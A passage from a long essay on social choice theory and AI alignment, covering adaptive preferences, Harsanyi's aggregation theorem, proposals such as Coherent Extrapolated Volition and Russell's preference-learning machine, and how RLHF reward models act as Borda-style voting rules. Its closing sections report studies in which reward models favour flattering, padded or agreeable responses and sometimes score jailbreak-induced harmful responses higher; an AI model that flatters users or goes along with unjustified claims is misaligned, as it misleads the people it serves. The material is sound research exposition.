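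*The American Soldier*, a study of the American army, gives the story some support. It found more frustration over promotion in the services where the chances of promotion were good. A real chance of promotion may have freed soldiers from sour grapes, or it may have given them inflated hopes. In the second case, a utilitarian could fairly disregard the frustration because it comes from a false belief. Elster concedes that the two explanations are hard to separate and that this leaves a gap in his argument.

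His central point holds despite that gap. Resigned contentment and ordinary contentment can produce the same ranking, and even the same utility, so a rule that receives only rankings or utilities must treat them alike. Sen and Williams add that people living under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to want freedom, and it would be odd to infer that freedom has no value for them.

### Private choices and public reasons

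In *The Market and the Forum*, Elster extends the argument from individual wants to politics. He argues that social choice theory treats voting as a kind of shopping. A shopper doesn't have to justify buying a blue coat, because the choice affects mainly the shopper, but a voter chooses among arrangements that other people will have to live with, and those people may object to a decision based on spite or resignation. Treating voting like shopping might be good enough if people affected one another only by dumping garbage in each other's backyards, but it is not a suitable way to decide what is just. It also doesn't stop the living from leaving their garbage to future generations, who cast no votes.

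The alternative he considers comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wanted citizens to change their preferences through public debate. In a debate about the common good, people can't argue for a policy merely because it benefits them. They have to offer reasons that others could accept. They may do so insincerely at first, but the theory is that they come to believe these reasons over time. Lewd would have trouble defending his wish that Prude should have to read the novel in such a debate. If he gave up that wish, he and Prude would no longer be unanimous for (a).

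Elster largely sympathizes with this idea but raises seven objections to relying on it. People with the time and confidence to take part come mostly from privileged groups. Honest people may still disagree about the common good. A little discussion can be worse than none if it persuades only some people to stop pursuing their own interests. Groups can make their members less reasonable. Unanimity may reflect conformity, so he would have more confidence in a decision that a minority voted against. People are also good at finding theories on which the common good requires what benefits them. He gives the economic theories behind the early Reagan administration as an example.

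The objection that matters most for aggregation is that discussion has to stop at some point, often sooner when the issue is important, and people who still disagree must then vote. Discussion can therefore supplement aggregation but not replace it. Arrow's theorem still applies to votes cast after careful discussion, unless the discussion has brought people's rankings closer together.

### Filtering preferences before counting them

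If some preferences do not deserve to count, one could remove them before aggregating the rest. In his 1986 essay *Laundering preferences*, Goodin argues that some preferences are so perverse that they forfeit any claim to respect. A rule based only on utility cannot distinguish feeding a starving person from indulging a sadist. He would have people exclude certain preferences, including some of their own.

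In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Chang (2000) discusses several kinds of preferences that might be removed, including external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. Removing these solves the problem of the two readers. If we count only each man's preferences about his own reading, Prude likes (b) and (c) equally and dislikes (a), while Lewd wants (b) and is indifferent between the other two, so neither man prefers another option to (b).

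The same filter would exclude a childless taxpayer's support for schools and anyone's wish that strangers should have enough to eat. Keeping those preferences while excluding Prude's meddling requires judging that it is better to want strangers fed than to want control over what they read. Hardly anyone would disagree with that judgement, but it does not come from the rankings. Economists who tried to repair utilitarianism soon met this problem. According to Sen and Williams, James Mirrlees suggested ignoring some of the unhappiness that people could decide not to feel. Peter Hammond went further and acknowledged that what he still called utility "may bear little relation to individual preferences".

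Counting only informed preferences looks more neutral. Harsanyi proposed to count what people would want if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he distinguishes these preferences from actual ones and considers the example of drug addiction. A milder example is that of parents in Charlotte who changed their school choices after seeing test scores.

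Informing people does not remove malice, however, since a sadist can be well informed. Harsanyi excluded sadism, envy and resentment by a separate rule, because he held that utilitarians start from goodwill towards others and have no duty to help anyone hurt people. That position is reasonable, but it relies on goodwill, a value that Harsanyi himself brought to the preferences.

It is also unclear how much people would need to know. Elster imagines raising people in the countryside every second year so that they could compare it fairly with the city. He says they would choose with more knowledge but have less character. A version of the labourer who had tried every way of life might want things that the actual labourer would not care about.

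People could vote on which preferences to filter out, but the sadist would vote too, and excluding him would require another filter. Sen's ranking of rankings is more promising because it lets each person say which of their own wants should count. That would help the Doritos eater and let Lewd withdraw his wish about Prude, but it would not exclude the wants of someone who is malicious and happy to be so. AI researchers who would collect people's values instead of their preferences also have to decide which values qualify.

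Sen and Williams consider a compromise in which something has value only if somebody wants it, but the strength of the desire does not measure the value. They also object to this view, because a freedom that only one person faintly desires could be enormously important, yet would become worthless as soon as that person gave up hope and stopped wanting it.

Defenders of plain aggregation say that any filter on preferences will end up serving whoever controls it. This worry is serious, because officials could tell contented farm workers that their contentment doesn't count. But counting every preference is also a moral decision, because it gives a sadist's pleasure the same standing as a hungry person's meal.

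A government can address adaptive preferences without discounting anyone's answer. Elster observes that if a person wants to do something, is free to do it and knows they are free not to, a lack of alternatives cannot have produced the want. A government that suspects sour grapes can therefore offer the labourer a real chance of city work and see whether he takes it. It must still decide which chances are worth paying for, but it can leave the question of what he ought to want to him.

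## Proposals for an AI that maximises humanity's combined preferences

Some AI researchers have tried to work out what a machine far more capable than people should aim for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that it should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that it should satisfy people's preferences and learn them from people's behaviour. Either machine would have to combine the preferences of billions of people who disagree. John Harsanyi made the best-known argument for doing this by adding them up.

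### What Yudkowsky and Russell proposed

Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's decision is for A but his volition, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is for B. The machine would model people's minds in enough detail to predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had spent longer growing up together. The prediction can set aside people's motives as well as correct their mistakes. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, killing Steve is not part of his volition.

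The machine would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Agreement would depend on how strong and clear people's preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so 10 per cent of humanity with a strong, clear preference might outweigh 60 per cent with a mild, confused one. The machine would also need more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake. If people's wishes do not agree on anything, the machine should shut down safely.

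Yudkowsky came to doubt these rules before he had finished the essay, because requiring wide agreement could make the programmers' first design too hard to replace. He wanted the machine to first work out what kind of system humanity would choose, and that system might not extrapolate anyone's wishes.

Russell gives his machine the single objective of satisfying human preferences, but leaves it uncertain about what they are. This uncertainty gives it a reason to ask questions and to let people switch it off. It would keep a separate model of each person's preferences, so nobody would have to write down one set of human values. Russell thinks a machine that served only its owner would be dangerous, because it would help her at other people's expense. But a machine that gave everyone equal weight might leave its owner to make her own dinner while it helped people in greater need.

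Russell draws on Harsanyi's theorem to explain how such a machine should weigh people's interests. Yudkowsky never proposes adding up utilities, and guesses that people would want only emergency help from the machine. Harsanyi's argument therefore supports Russell's proposal more directly than Yudkowsky's. But if 10 per cent of humanity can outweigh 60 per cent, Yudkowsky also needs a way to compare how strongly different people want things.

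### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's 1955 theorem is about gambles, meaning options that could lead to several outcomes with known probabilities. It has three premises.

- Each person ranks gambles by expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- Society also ranks gambles by expected utility.
- If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, society does too, and if somebody also finds it better, society ranks it higher.

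It follows that society's utility for an option x is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x).

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the proof with an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so for each of them a banana has utility 1 and a coconut has utility 0. Ann finds an apple as good as a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of a banana and a 40 per cent chance of a coconut, so an apple has utility 0.6 for her. Measured the same way, a strawberry has utility 0.8 for Bob. On society's scale, the outcome where both get bananas has utility 1 and the outcome where both get coconuts has utility 0. The example then compares two gambles on a coin toss.

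| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Second gamble | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

In both gambles, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Both are indifferent between the gambles, so by the third premise society is too. By the second premise, society values each gamble at the average of its two outcomes. Coconuts for both is worth 0, so an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob must together be worth the sum of the second gamble's two outcomes, which is why society's utility has to be a sum.

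The weights come from cases where only one person's fruit varies. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, society must agree with Ann that an apple is as good as a 60 per cent chance of a banana, so an apple for Ann is worth 0.6 times the value society assigns to a banana for Ann. If society assigns 0.5 each to a banana for Ann alone and a banana for Bob alone, the apple and the strawberry together are worth 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7.

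Harsanyi's theorem does not contradict Arrow's, because it covers one given set of preferences, and the weights could be different for another set. *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* points out that the theorem also allows unequal weights, so some people's votes can count more than others'.

Harsanyi had a separate argument for giving everyone's utility equal weight. He held that a moral judgement is one that someone would make if they had an equal chance of ending up in anyone's place, with that individual's tastes and circumstances. Such a person would maximise the average of everyone's utilities. The philosopher John Rawls thought that people who did not know their place in society would instead make the worst position as good as possible. That requires a rule for choosing under risk that Greaves calls highly non-standard in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate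 on utilitarianism*.

People who care about equality can reject the premises. In the first gamble, Ann and Bob either both do well or both do badly, while in the second, one does well and the other does badly. Someone who values equality for its own sake would prefer the first gamble, even though neither Ann nor Bob prefers it.

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the premise that society follows expected utility theory. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two equally sick patients. Tossing a coin seems fairer than giving the dose to the first patient. But if the two outcomes are equally good, a society that follows expected utility theory must rank the coin toss no higher.

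### Putting people on one scale

Suppose a machine has to choose between X and Y for two people, and gives them equal weight.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Total | Person 2, doubled | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

X wins with the first set of numbers and Y wins with the second. But as in the town road example, the doubling doesn't change anyone's preferences, including their preferences between gambles.

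This is a serious problem for a machine that learns from behaviour. A thousand choices might show how person 2 would bet on X, Y and many other outcomes, but not whether the right number is 0.8 or 1.6. Watching for longer would not help, so the machine needs an assumption about how one person's scale relates to another's.

One method is to set everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, so that X and Y tie. But this gives a person who barely cares the same influence as a person whose life is at stake. As under the Borda count, the result can also depend on an option that cannot win. Suppose there is also an option Z, which person 1 places halfway between X and Y, and person 2 places as far below X as Y is above it. Person 2's numbers become 0 for Z, 0.5 for X and 1 for Y. The totals are then 1.5 for X, 1 for Y and 0.5 for Z, so X wins, although neither person has changed their mind about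 X and Y.

In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends comparing utility between people and draws on the economist Francis Edgeworth's unit of utility, the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe that, by this measure, people who notice finer differences would gain more from the same rise in income. An AI that used this unit would tend to favour the most sensitive people.

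Harsanyi argued that anyone whose choices satisfy his premises acts as if they had compared people's utilities, just as a rational gambler acts as if they had assigned probabilities. He was right, but his argument doesn't determine which comparison a machine should act on. A principle of impartiality, under which swapping two people's levels of well-being makes no moral difference, would put everyone's utilities on the same scale, but applying it still requires knowing when two people are equally well off.

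Rough comparisons of how much different people gain or lose are often easy. Hardly anyone doubts that a torturer gains less than the victim loses, and a machine could act on that without knowing exactly how to weigh one person's preferences against another's. But to maximise a total, it also needs weights for close cases, and whoever sets them will decide some of those cases.

### Does the sum measure welfare?

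Even with a common unit, the theorem may not support utilitarianism. Amartya Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, objected that Harsanyi's utilities describe which gambles are worth taking, not how well off a person is. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being, which makes them prefer a safe outcome to a double-or-nothing bet. Giving two people 5 units of well-being each produces the same total as giving one person 10 and the other nothing, but the utilities add up to about 4.5 for the equal split and 3.2 for the unequal one, so Harsanyi's formula favours the equal split. This view satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises but is not utilitarian. Philosophers call it prioritarianism, because it gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off.

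Greaves replies that the objection assumes an independent measure of well-being that may not exist. People can say that one life goes better than another, but before decision theory they had no precise meaning for "twice as much better". Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use her analogy of boxes in a warehouse. We can tell which box is bigger by trying to fit each one through a door, but "twice the size" could mean twice the height or twice the volume. If well-being is vague in the same way, Harsanyi chose a reasonable way to make it precise rather than confusing two quantities. Mongin (1994) defended Harsanyi differently, by proving a version of the theorem that covers many possible sets of individual utilities instead of one. He argued that this answered at least one of Sen's major objections, though some questions of interpretation remained.

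Greaves's reply defends Harsanyi convincingly, but it is less useful to someone designing an AI. If several measures of well-being are equally legitimate and favour different outcomes, choosing one is a moral decision. Greaves also accepts that Harsanyi established only a weighted sum of individual utilities.

### Agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs

Harsanyi's third premise is most persuasive when everyone agrees on the probabilities. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) argued that society has no good reason to respect a unanimous preference when people hold it for conflicting reasons. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that both favour war because each is confident of winning. At least one side is wrong, so their agreement is a poor argument for the war.

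Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that society can respect people's unanimous preferences either before or after they learn how things turn out. It can do both if everyone accepts the same probabilities, but if people's probabilities differ, the two aims can conflict and Harsanyi's theorem no longer holds in general.

In *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), Andrew Critch and Russell kept the unanimity premise and worked out what it requires of a machine. Suppose a machine must give a prize to Ann or Bob. Ann thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of rain tomorrow, while Bob thinks there is a 10 per cent chance. The machine could toss a coin, or it could give the prize to Ann if it rains and to Bob if it stays dry. Both prefer the second option, because each expects it to give them a 90 per cent chance of winning instead of 50. To respect this agreement, the machine must favour Ann once it has rained.

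In general, such a machine has to multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what then happened. If Ann and Bob start with equal weights, rain leaves Ann with nine times Bob's weight. Over the years, people whose predictions fail would have less and less weight, even if they were merely badly informed. They might have agreed to this at the start, but only because they expected to be right, which is the kind of agreement Mongin distrusted.

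Another approach is to count people's values but not their factual beliefs. Greaves cites an argument by Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have authority over their own tastes, but that their factual beliefs deserve no such deference. Yudkowsky's extrapolation follows the same idea. Fred wants the diamond, which is in box B, so his volition is for box B whatever he believes about where the diamond is. The machine would then have to decide which beliefs are correct. That is unobjectionable when the belief is about which box holds a diamond, but correcting someone's religious beliefs could change most of what they value.

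### Whose preferences count, and how to measure them

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, note that Russell counts antisocial preferences among the difficulties for his approach. Harsanyi would leave sadism, envy and resentment out of the sum, but this conflicts with his third premise. Suppose two rivals would each like a bonus, but envy each other so much that both would rather neither got one. Without the envy, the sum favours giving both a bonus, against their unanimous wish. Harsanyi can apply the theorem to the filtered preferences instead, but then it no longer guarantees that the machine will respect a wish everyone actually has.

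Yudkowsky would not filter anything out in advance. He worries that 80 per cent of people might remain selfish even after extrapolation. They might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, or to exclude the other 20 per cent from the process. But he thinks that programmers who wrote in protections against this would be taking over the world. He also expects that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights himself, at least three would be wrong. A possible safeguard is a "Last Judge", a single person who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or shut the machine down, though this veto would also be a filter.

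Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers must themselves decide whose views count, how to measure those views and how to combine them before an AI can find out what society wants. He compares this with women getting the vote in the United States, which first required men to vote for it.

Yudkowsky would start with the preferences of people alive today and let those people decide whether to include chimpanzees. Baum points out that people not yet born may vastly outnumber the living, who tend to care less about the future than about the present. Excluding children, as elections do, would leave out about a quarter of humanity. AI systems, if included, could outvote everyone else because they are easy to copy.

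Different ways of measuring people's views can give opposite answers. A review of 41 studies found discount rates for future gains and losses ranging from minus 6 per cent, which means valuing later ones more than present ones, to infinity, which means giving later ones no value. Baum also imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that copied her driving would speed, but one that followed her views on how she should drive would save energy. Extrapolating people's views would not necessarily give a better answer than either method. The philosopher David Benatar concluded after careful reasoning that people should stop having children, and Baum thinks that in his case common sense was better.

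Combining the views again raises the problem of comparing their strength, and some people hold values they won't trade for anything. If one person thinks that heavy pollution is always wrong and another thinks that nobody may ever restrict driving, a machine could measure both views as infinitely strong. Capping the strength of these views would let the machine decide, but would misrepresent both people.

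Somebody could also manipulate the total. GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, a summary of a later paper by Baum, mentions that people might even change who makes up society, through fertility policy or genocide.

Baum concedes that combining people's views may reduce how far designers impose their own. That is an advantage over letting designers write the machine's values themselves, but the method is not neutral. Yudkowsky agrees, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

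### One system planning for everyone

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that maximising humanity's combined preferences is computationally intractable, gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, and does not suit the variety of human interests or the many uses of AI.

The computation is difficult because people's lives affect one another. If a machine makes one yes-or-no decision for each of 300 people, there are more possible combinations than atoms in the observable universe. The machine could make independent decisions one at a time, but decisions about jobs, housing and roads depend on one another. A defender can answer that the machine only needs to find a better plan than existing institutions would produce, not the best one. This is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that the machine maximises humanity's combined preferences.

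Combining preferences this way gives people an incentive to exaggerate. In the example with X and Y, person 2 gets Y by convincing the machine that the right number is 1.6 instead of 0.8. Learning from behaviour does not prevent this, because people who know that a machine is watching can act as if they cared more than they do. The Clarke tax discourages exaggeration, but it relies on money as the common unit. A machine that could read people's minds, as Yudkowsky imagines, would make lying harder, but many people would object to having their minds read.

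Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer many AI systems, each following norms for its role that the people concerned have agreed on. Yudkowsky anticipated a similar proposal, that the machine should serve each individual separately. He replies that a collective system can later give individuals control, whereas a system built around fixed rules for individuals could never correct a mistake in those rules. He also suggests that humanity might have the machine set only a few background rules that people can understand, instead of managing the details of their lives.

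This reply depends on the first system working well enough to hand over control. Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers must at some point start the machine irrevocably. Russell's machine is supposed to let people switch it off, but if it serves billions of people who disagree, somebody has to decide whose attempt to switch it off should succeed. With many separate systems, people could correct or replace one while the others kept working.

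## Reward models trained on many people's comparisons

Companies routinely train language models on the combined preferences of a few dozen or a few thousand people. The usual method is RLHF, and its mathematics comes from statistics, where it is used to estimate one hidden quantity from many noisy judgements. If people disagree because they want different things, the same calculation works as a voting rule, which in its simplest form is the Borda count.

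### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text. They have it write two or more responses to a prompt, and a person, called an annotator, picks the better of two. One widely used public dataset, HH-RLHF from the AI company Anthropic, contains about 169,000 such choices.

The choices cover a tiny fraction of what a model could write, so developers fit a reward model, a learned function that gives any response a score. They usually assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If r(y) is the score of response y, the probability that an annotator prefers y to z is

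P(y over z) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(z))).

How often a response wins depends only on the gap between the two scores. With equal scores, each response wins half the time. A response one point ahead wins 73 per cent of the time, and a response three points ahead wins 95 per cent.

To fit the scores, developers add up −log P(chosen over rejected) for every comparison and adjust the reward model until this total, called the loss, is as small as possible. A choice that the reward model gave a probability of 90 per cent adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one it gave 10 per cent adds about 2.3, so the mistakes that add most are those where the model gave the rejected answer a high probability.

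The last step is to train the language model to write responses that score highly. Left unchecked, it can drift into odd text that happens to get a high score, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training then maximises

average score − (1/β) × divergence from the original model,

where the divergence measures how much the probabilities of different responses have changed. A larger β allows more drift. Ideally, each response ends up with a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(β × score).

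### Where the noise model becomes a voting rule

Suppose 60 per cent of choices favour response A over response B. This could be because everyone finds A slightly better but picks the wrong one 40 per cent of the time, or because 60 per cent of people always want A and 40 per cent always want B. Both cases produce the same dataset and the same fitted scores. More data will bring the scores closer to the truth if the disagreement is noise. But if people really want different things, there is no shared truth to approach, and the scores determine which group gets its way. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes fitting the reward in that case as a form of preference aggregation.

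In an ideal case, a reward model's scores rank responses by their average win rate. This requires unlimited comparisons, every pair compared equally often, and a model that can give each response any score. A response's average win rate is the share of annotators who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses. This average is the Borda count on a different scale. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) stated the result for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*, though the equation behind it goes back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

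The proof is short. When the loss is as low as possible, moving any single score up or down cannot lower it further. For the Bradley–Terry loss, this means that for every response y,

average predicted win rate of y = average observed win rate of y.

The reward model may be wrong about individual pairs, but its predicted average win rate for each response matches the observed one. If y has a higher score than x, the model predicts that y beats x more than half the time and wins more often than x against every other response. So y's predicted average is higher than x's, and its observed average must be too. If some response wins every comparison, no finite score is high enough for it, but a small penalty on large scores solves that without changing the order.

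Suppose the annotators are the five voters from the earlier example, three of whom rank A over B over C and two B over C over A. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with B and the same share with C. B wins 40 per cent against A and all of them against C, an average of 70 per cent. C averages 20 per cent. The best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first | Reward model's prediction |
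|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, although the averages are correct. A beats both rivals in a majority vote, but B gets the highest score. Training then magnifies B's small lead. If the original model was equally likely to give each response, the trained model chooses B 51 per cent of the time and A 38 per cent when β is 1, and chooses B more than 95 per cent of the time when β is 10.

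Developers often show a pair of responses to several annotators and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority vote. Under that rule A comes first, so this data-cleaning step determines the winner.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the same averaging happens over anything that influences annotators but is missing from the reward model's input, which they call hidden context. In HH-RLHF, annotators chose the more helpful response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others, and a reward model trained on both has no information about which criterion each annotator used. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness choices scored the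 harmful response higher 52 per cent of the time. The figure was 4 per cent for a model trained only on the harmlessness choices and 25 per cent for one trained on both. When they instead predicted a range of scores for each response and ranked responses by the low end of the range, the figure fell from 25 to 13 per cent, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell by two percentage points.

They also imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The comparisons do not show that the information matters far more to the few who need it, so the Borda winner can have much lower total utility than the best response. Annotators may also gain by misreporting their preferences, as in any Borda count.

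### Bland answers and near-duplicates

Suppose 100 annotators compare four wedding toasts. From best to worst, 51 rank them funny, safe, dull, solemn, and 49 rank them solemn, safe, dull, funny. The safe toast wins 67 per cent of its comparisons, the funny one 51 per cent, the solemn one 49 per cent and the dull one 33 per cent. The safe toast gets the highest score, although no annotator ranks it first.

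This is a long-standing criticism of the Borda count, which favors options that many people find acceptable over options that some love and others dislike. A developer may want answers that few people object to when the question is about abortion or a medical diagnosis, but favoring such answers makes a wedding toast worse. A single reward model has to score both kinds of response.

In RLHF, the options are whatever responses the model wrote, and many of them may say the same thing in slightly different words. Suppose we add three reworded copies of A to the five-annotator example, and annotators are evenly split between the versions of A. Each version of A now averages 0.54 and B averages 0.52, so A wins even though no one has changed their mind about A, B or C.

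Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that the standard method has this weakness and tested it with the prompt "Describe Paris". They used GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions and to play three kinds of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The reward model scored descriptions about romance highest on the original dataset, but scored descriptions about art highest after the researchers added near-duplicates.

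They weight each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. If the possible responses are points in a square and the dataset has responses at three of the corners, the two at opposite corners get a weight of 0.375 each, and the one between them gets 0.25. Adding a near-duplicate of one of the opposite-corner responses gives that pair a combined weight of 0.42, while the other two drop slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. A comparison counts in proportion to the weights of both responses, so copies mostly share one response's influence instead of adding to it. With this weighting, adding the duplicates in the "Describe Paris" test barely changed the scores. In the five-annotator example, B ranks first again when the four versions of A share one response's weight.

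The repair needs a measure of how similar two responses are, and it assumes that people feel much the same about similar responses. Some measures will rate "take the tablets with alcohol" as very similar to "never take the tablets with alcohol". Procaccia and colleagues also say that their test does not show how often duplicates cause problems in practice.

### Overruling a unanimous preference

If a reward model can score each response independently, a response that everyone prefers to another always gets the higher score. Real reward models can't do this, because they also have to score responses nobody has compared. They compute scores from features of the text, so changing the score of one response changes the scores of others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that a reward model can then score one response above another even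 when every annotator prefers the other.

Their construction works with a reward model that sees only two features, which we can call detail and warmth.

| Response | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 |

Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank response D over E and E over F because they like detail and like warmth even more. The other 40 per cent dislike detail, don't care about warmth, and rank the responses in reverse. If the score must be a weighted sum of the two features, the best fit weights detail at 0.27 and warmth at zero.

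We can extend the example by adding a slightly reworded version of each response. The new version of F has a little less detail and a little more warmth. Everyone prefers it to F, the 60 per cent because it is warmer and the 40 per cent because it is less detailed. But the two versions have almost the same features, so this comparison barely affects the weights. The reward model still rewards detail and gives no weight to warmth, so it scores the version everyone prefers below the original.

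The result holds for a family of loss functions that includes the Bradley–Terry loss. Ge and colleagues showed that every linear rule of this kind that uses only majority preferences can fail in the same way, but they designed a more complicated rule that always respects unanimous preferences.

A large neural network has far more than two features, and some developers adjust all of them during training. According to Halpern and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy showed that the failure can also occur in reward models more complex than linear ones. These theorems show that the failure can happen but not that it is common, and annotators rarely agree completely anyway.

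### How much annotators disagree

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to compare pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. They agreed with the choices already in the dataset 56 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with its annotators 63 per cent of the time. Wu also cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which people's preferences diverged on more than 30 per cent of examples for systematic reasons.

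People also disagree with themselves. Ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember details about their users, repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68 per cent of the time. Two people with identical tastes who were this inconsistent would also agree with each other only 68 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different material and this one was small, but it suggests that inconsistency within individuals could account for a large part of the disagreement in such datasets. The Bradley–Terry model was built for this kind of noise, provided the inconsistency is random.

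Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some of the variation in annotators' answers is not random, and that some answers do not express a preference at all. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings between a user and a chatbot at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another dataset, annotators rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing but used different words, 71 per cent of paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, and 17 per cent were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

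Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. This shows how much the verdicts depend on which annotators are included, but not that the new verdicts are better. The more consistent annotators rated prompts as more harmful on average, and an annotator who rated every prompt 100 would be perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way would improve a reward model.

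In Wu's experiment, after a participant chose a response, the next page sometimes showed the rejected one under a heading saying that they had selected it, and asked them to explain why it was better. Participants didn't object to 91 per cent of 200 such swaps. One praised the accuracy of an answer they had just rejected, which called Lucifer a planet. The result suggests that many of these preferences are weakly held, much like the dollar values that survey respondents gave to Prince William Sound. It doesn't mean that 91 per cent of real choices are wrong, because companies don't swap their annotators' choices, and some participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

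### Length, flattery and order

Random mistakes tend to cancel out in a large dataset, but a shared bias shifts the average win rate, and therefore the score.

Length is the best-known suspected source of bias in these comparisons. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test in several languages, people chose the longer response in 60.2 per cent of comparisons. AI judges, which developers use as cheap substitutes for annotators, did so in 64.9 per cent. But longer responses often contain more, so the figures do not show that people like length for its own sake.

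Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to separate the two by having a language model rewrite responses to add padding, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness while changing as little else as possible. On average, people slightly disliked the additions, with a correlation of −0.12 between these features and their choices. For a strong reward model, the correlation was +0.36. Across all the models in the study, model choices differed from those of most people in 39 per cent of cases.

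The training data may explain this. When only one of two responses used a list, annotators had chosen the list 65.5 per cent of the time. Perhaps those responses were also better organised or more complete, but a list is easier for a reward model to detect than good organisation. The model can therefore learn a preference that annotators don't have, even if every annotator chose sensibly. Further training on examples where the padded or flattering version lost reduced the disagreement from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, but most of it remained.

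How much people's comparisons favor flattery depends heavily on whom developers ask and how. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to score how far each response in three datasets of human choices agreed with the user. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

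| Dataset | Who chose | Gap overall | Gap when the user made an invalid moral or personal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, in a study of diverse values | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Much of the overall gap came from cases where the user was right, and agreeing with them then is not flattery. More worryingly, the last column shows that when a user's moral claim was unjustified, visitors to Chatbot Arena clearly favoured responses that went along with it, while annotators for Community Alignment slightly favoured those that did not. This difference weakens the popular explanation that chatbots flatter because people like flattery. It also shows how much the setting affects the preferences that developers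 collect, just as the questionnaire affected the preferences recorded in the oil-spill survey.

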